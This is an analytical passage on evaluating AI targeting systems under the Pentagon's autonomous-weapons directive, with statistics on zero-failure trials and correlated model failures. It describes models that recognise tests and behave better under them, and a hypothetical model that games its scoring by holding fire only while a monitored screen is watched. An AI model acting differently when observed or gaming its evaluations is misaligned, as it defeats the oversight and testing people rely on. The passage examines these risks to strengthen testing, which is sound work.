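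The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires realistic testing of hardware and software, including against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask for instructions. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials review an autonomous weapon before formal development and before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. Changes that come from machine learning require further tests.

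These requirements are sensible, but the directive sets no maximum error rate, so testers and officials have to decide how much evidence is enough. They may also have less help, because in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people.

The directive covers weapons, so it may not apply to a language model that suggests targets to an officer at headquarters. The developers' own tests do not fill this gap. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) notes that the leading laboratories set most of their own safety standards, and that the tests they use to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover international law or military decision support.

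### Three thousand trials without a mistake

Suppose an army runs 3,000 realistic trials of a weapon. In each trial, the weapon could commit a violation, such as attacking a civilian, but it never does. Its real violation rate could still be well above zero, so the result doesn't prove that the weapon is safe.

Let *p* be the true chance of a violation in any one engagement. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how large *p* could be before such a clean record became surprising, meaning that it would happen less than 5 percent of the time. That limit is the solution of

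(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

and for large *n* it is close to 3/*n*. For 3,000 trials, it comes to about 0.001, or 0.1 percent. A weapon with that violation rate would still pass the whole test about one time in 20. If the army then used it in 50,000 engagements, it could expect about 50 violations.

| Trials without a violation | Highest rate at 95% confidence | Expected violations in 50,000 engagements at that rate |
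|---|---|---|
| 32 | about 9% | about 4,500 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 500 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 50 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | about 5 |
| 150,000 | about 0.002% | about 1 |

These numbers are upper limits on the failure rate. The weapon that passed 3,000 trials may fail much less often than its limit, but 3,000 trials are too few to show that. The top row applies to the three OpenAI models that never marked the Minab school in 32 trials. They could still mark it as often as about one time in eleven.

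No army has tested a rifleman 3,000 times either, and soldiers also commit violations. A machine with 50 violations in 50,000 engagements might be an improvement on the soldiers it replaced. To show this, an army would need an equally reliable violation rate for the soldiers, and surveys that rely on what soldiers admit can't provide one.

### Why copies make the test weaker

The calculation assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the situations the weapon will meet. Testers seldom manage this, because realistic scenes are expensive. They are more likely to build 100 scenes and run each one 30 times, which also makes 3,000 trials. If the model treats a given scene the same way every time, the other 29 runs add no information, and the army has only 100 independent trials.

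Statisticians handle this with an effective sample size:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of runs per scene, and ρ measures how alike the results of those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 30 runs per scene and ρ at 0.5, the 3,000 trials give only as much information as about 194 independent ones. The limit on the violation rate then rises to roughly 1.5 percent, or about 770 violations in 50,000 engagements. With ρ at 1, the limit is about 3 percent, or 1,500 violations.

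Testing 30 copies of the weapon once each in every scene wouldn't help, because they all run the same model. Testing 30 soldiers would be more informative because they have different eyesight, fears and scruples. If all of them spared the burned man by the vehicle, the next soldier probably would too.

Using many copies of one model also creates a risk after the weapon enters service, because every copy can make the same mistake. Violations by fifty different soldiers would probably be scattered over a war, and officers would have time to react to the early ones. A model's violations are more likely to come close together, when the force meets a kind of scene that the tests left out. For example, a model might commit no violations in 3,000 test scenes, none of which included families sheltering under camouflage nets taken from an abandoned army post. If 2 percent of the 50,000 engagements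 involve such families and every copy mistakes them for soldiers, the force will attack 1,000 groups of civilians.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better because it has noticed that it is in a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did. Suppose a targeting model commits no violations in 3,000 trials but recognises 90 percent of them as tests. Only the other 300 are evidence of how it would behave in war, so the upper limit on its violation rate goes back up to 1 percent, or about 500 violations. If it recognises every trial, the test sets no limit.

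Testers can't simply discard the trials a model has recognised as tests, because its output may not show that it recognised them. A simulated battlefield contains plenty of clues, such as repeated trees or people who never ask for food. Models can also pass a test without doing what it was meant to measure. NIST, the American standards agency, explains that models can find and exploit loopholes in their tasks, a behaviour that training by reward can encourage. For example, a model could score very highly for restraint by learning to hold fire whenever the scoring program was monitoring a particular screen, even if it showed no restraint at other times.

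Records from real operations avoid this problem because the operations are not tests. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found increased civilian harm and no evidence that the technology had reduced it. This comparison can't show whether AI caused the increase, because harm also depends on the rules in force and the enemy's behaviour. The records also depend on honest reporting. Until Central Command heard about the children, the Minab strike would have been recorded as a hit on part of a naval base.

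### Rules, dispositions and both together

Because no practical test can establish that a model's character is safe enough, the other safeguards between the model and the weapon matter. The obvious arrangement is to let either a fixed rule or the model's own judgment block an attack, with neither able to override the other's block. Arkin's ethical governor would supply the rules, and the model would replace the aggressive controller that those rules restrain.

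How much the model's judgment adds to the rules depends on whether the two fail for different reasons. Suppose each misses 10 percent of unlawful attacks. If the failures are unrelated, only about 1 percent get past both. If both depend on the same wrong label, they may miss the same 10 percent, and the second check then adds no protection. Wrong refusals add up either way. If each blocks 2 percent of lawful attacks, together they could block nearly 4 percent, and soldiers may die because of some of those refusals.

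Four cases show where each safeguard is likely to fail.

| Case | Fixed rule | Trained disposition | Either can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrendering soldier | Reliable for the signs it lists, blind to others | May understand unlisted signs, but not dependably | Clear signs always count, and unusual ones may |
| Mislabelled school | A ban on attacking schools fails; a limit on the age of the data works | May notice the playground if it sees a recent picture | The rule demands a new picture, and the model examines it |
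| Unlawful order | Holds until someone with authority switches it off | May recognise the crime, but its owner can retrain it | The plotters have to defeat both |
| Enemy feeding false data | Predictable, so an enemy can plan around it | May notice a contradiction, or believe a good story | Fixed limits cap the damage from a successful trick |

A rule against firing at people with raised hands needs only a camera that can detect raised hands, and testers can check it in thousands of poses. But it doesn't protect a man too badly hurt to raise his arms in surrender. A model with a disposition to spare people who have stopped fighting might recognise him, though the Vals AI models often marked people like him as targets. Using the rule and the model together is clearly better than the rule alone here, because the model can only add to the people the weapon spares, but anyone whom neither recognises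 is still unprotected.

A rule against attacking schools would not have stopped the strike at Minab, because the database listed the school as a military building. A program that refused any fixed target nobody had checked against a recent image, say from the past 30 days, could probably have prevented it. The program would not need to recognise a school, and somebody would have had to look at the painted walls. A careless officer might look and still approve the target, so a model that points out the football pitch would be a useful second check. Good character alone would have done little if the model received only the coordinates and the old label.

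An officer might order a drone to kill two shipwrecked survivors. A built-in rule protecting people in the water would block the attack, unless the officer could turn the rule off, as operators could in Arkin's design. A model might identify the order as criminal even if nobody had thought to write a rule about shipwrecks. The Pentagon's chatbot evidently has the legal knowledge to do this, but it has not been shown to act on that knowledge. Using both a rule and a model makes the crime harder to commit, because the officer would need one group of people to remove the rule and another to replace the model, and someone in either group might object. But a government that controls both groups can still get a machine that obeys.

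An enemy can feed a targeting system false data, and rules are the most vulnerable to this because they are predictable, so the enemy knows which signs to fake. It can paint a red cross on an ammunition store to protect it, or make a bus look like a troop carrier. Lawfare describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which eight Marines got past a system trained to detect them, some by turning somersaults and some by hiding under a cardboard box. A person would have found the box suspicious. A capable model might flag it too, and might also flag a troop carrier stopping outside a clinic as odd. But an enemy can also write false reports, and these can mislead a model that reads them.

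The most useful rules in this case don't depend on what the camera sees. A time limit, a geographic boundary and a limit on the number of strikes still work when the enemy fools the camera, provided the enemy hasn't also jammed or faked the weapon's position signal. A weapon that must ask a person before a third strike can still destroy a bus full of families, but it can't go on to destroy forty more without approval.
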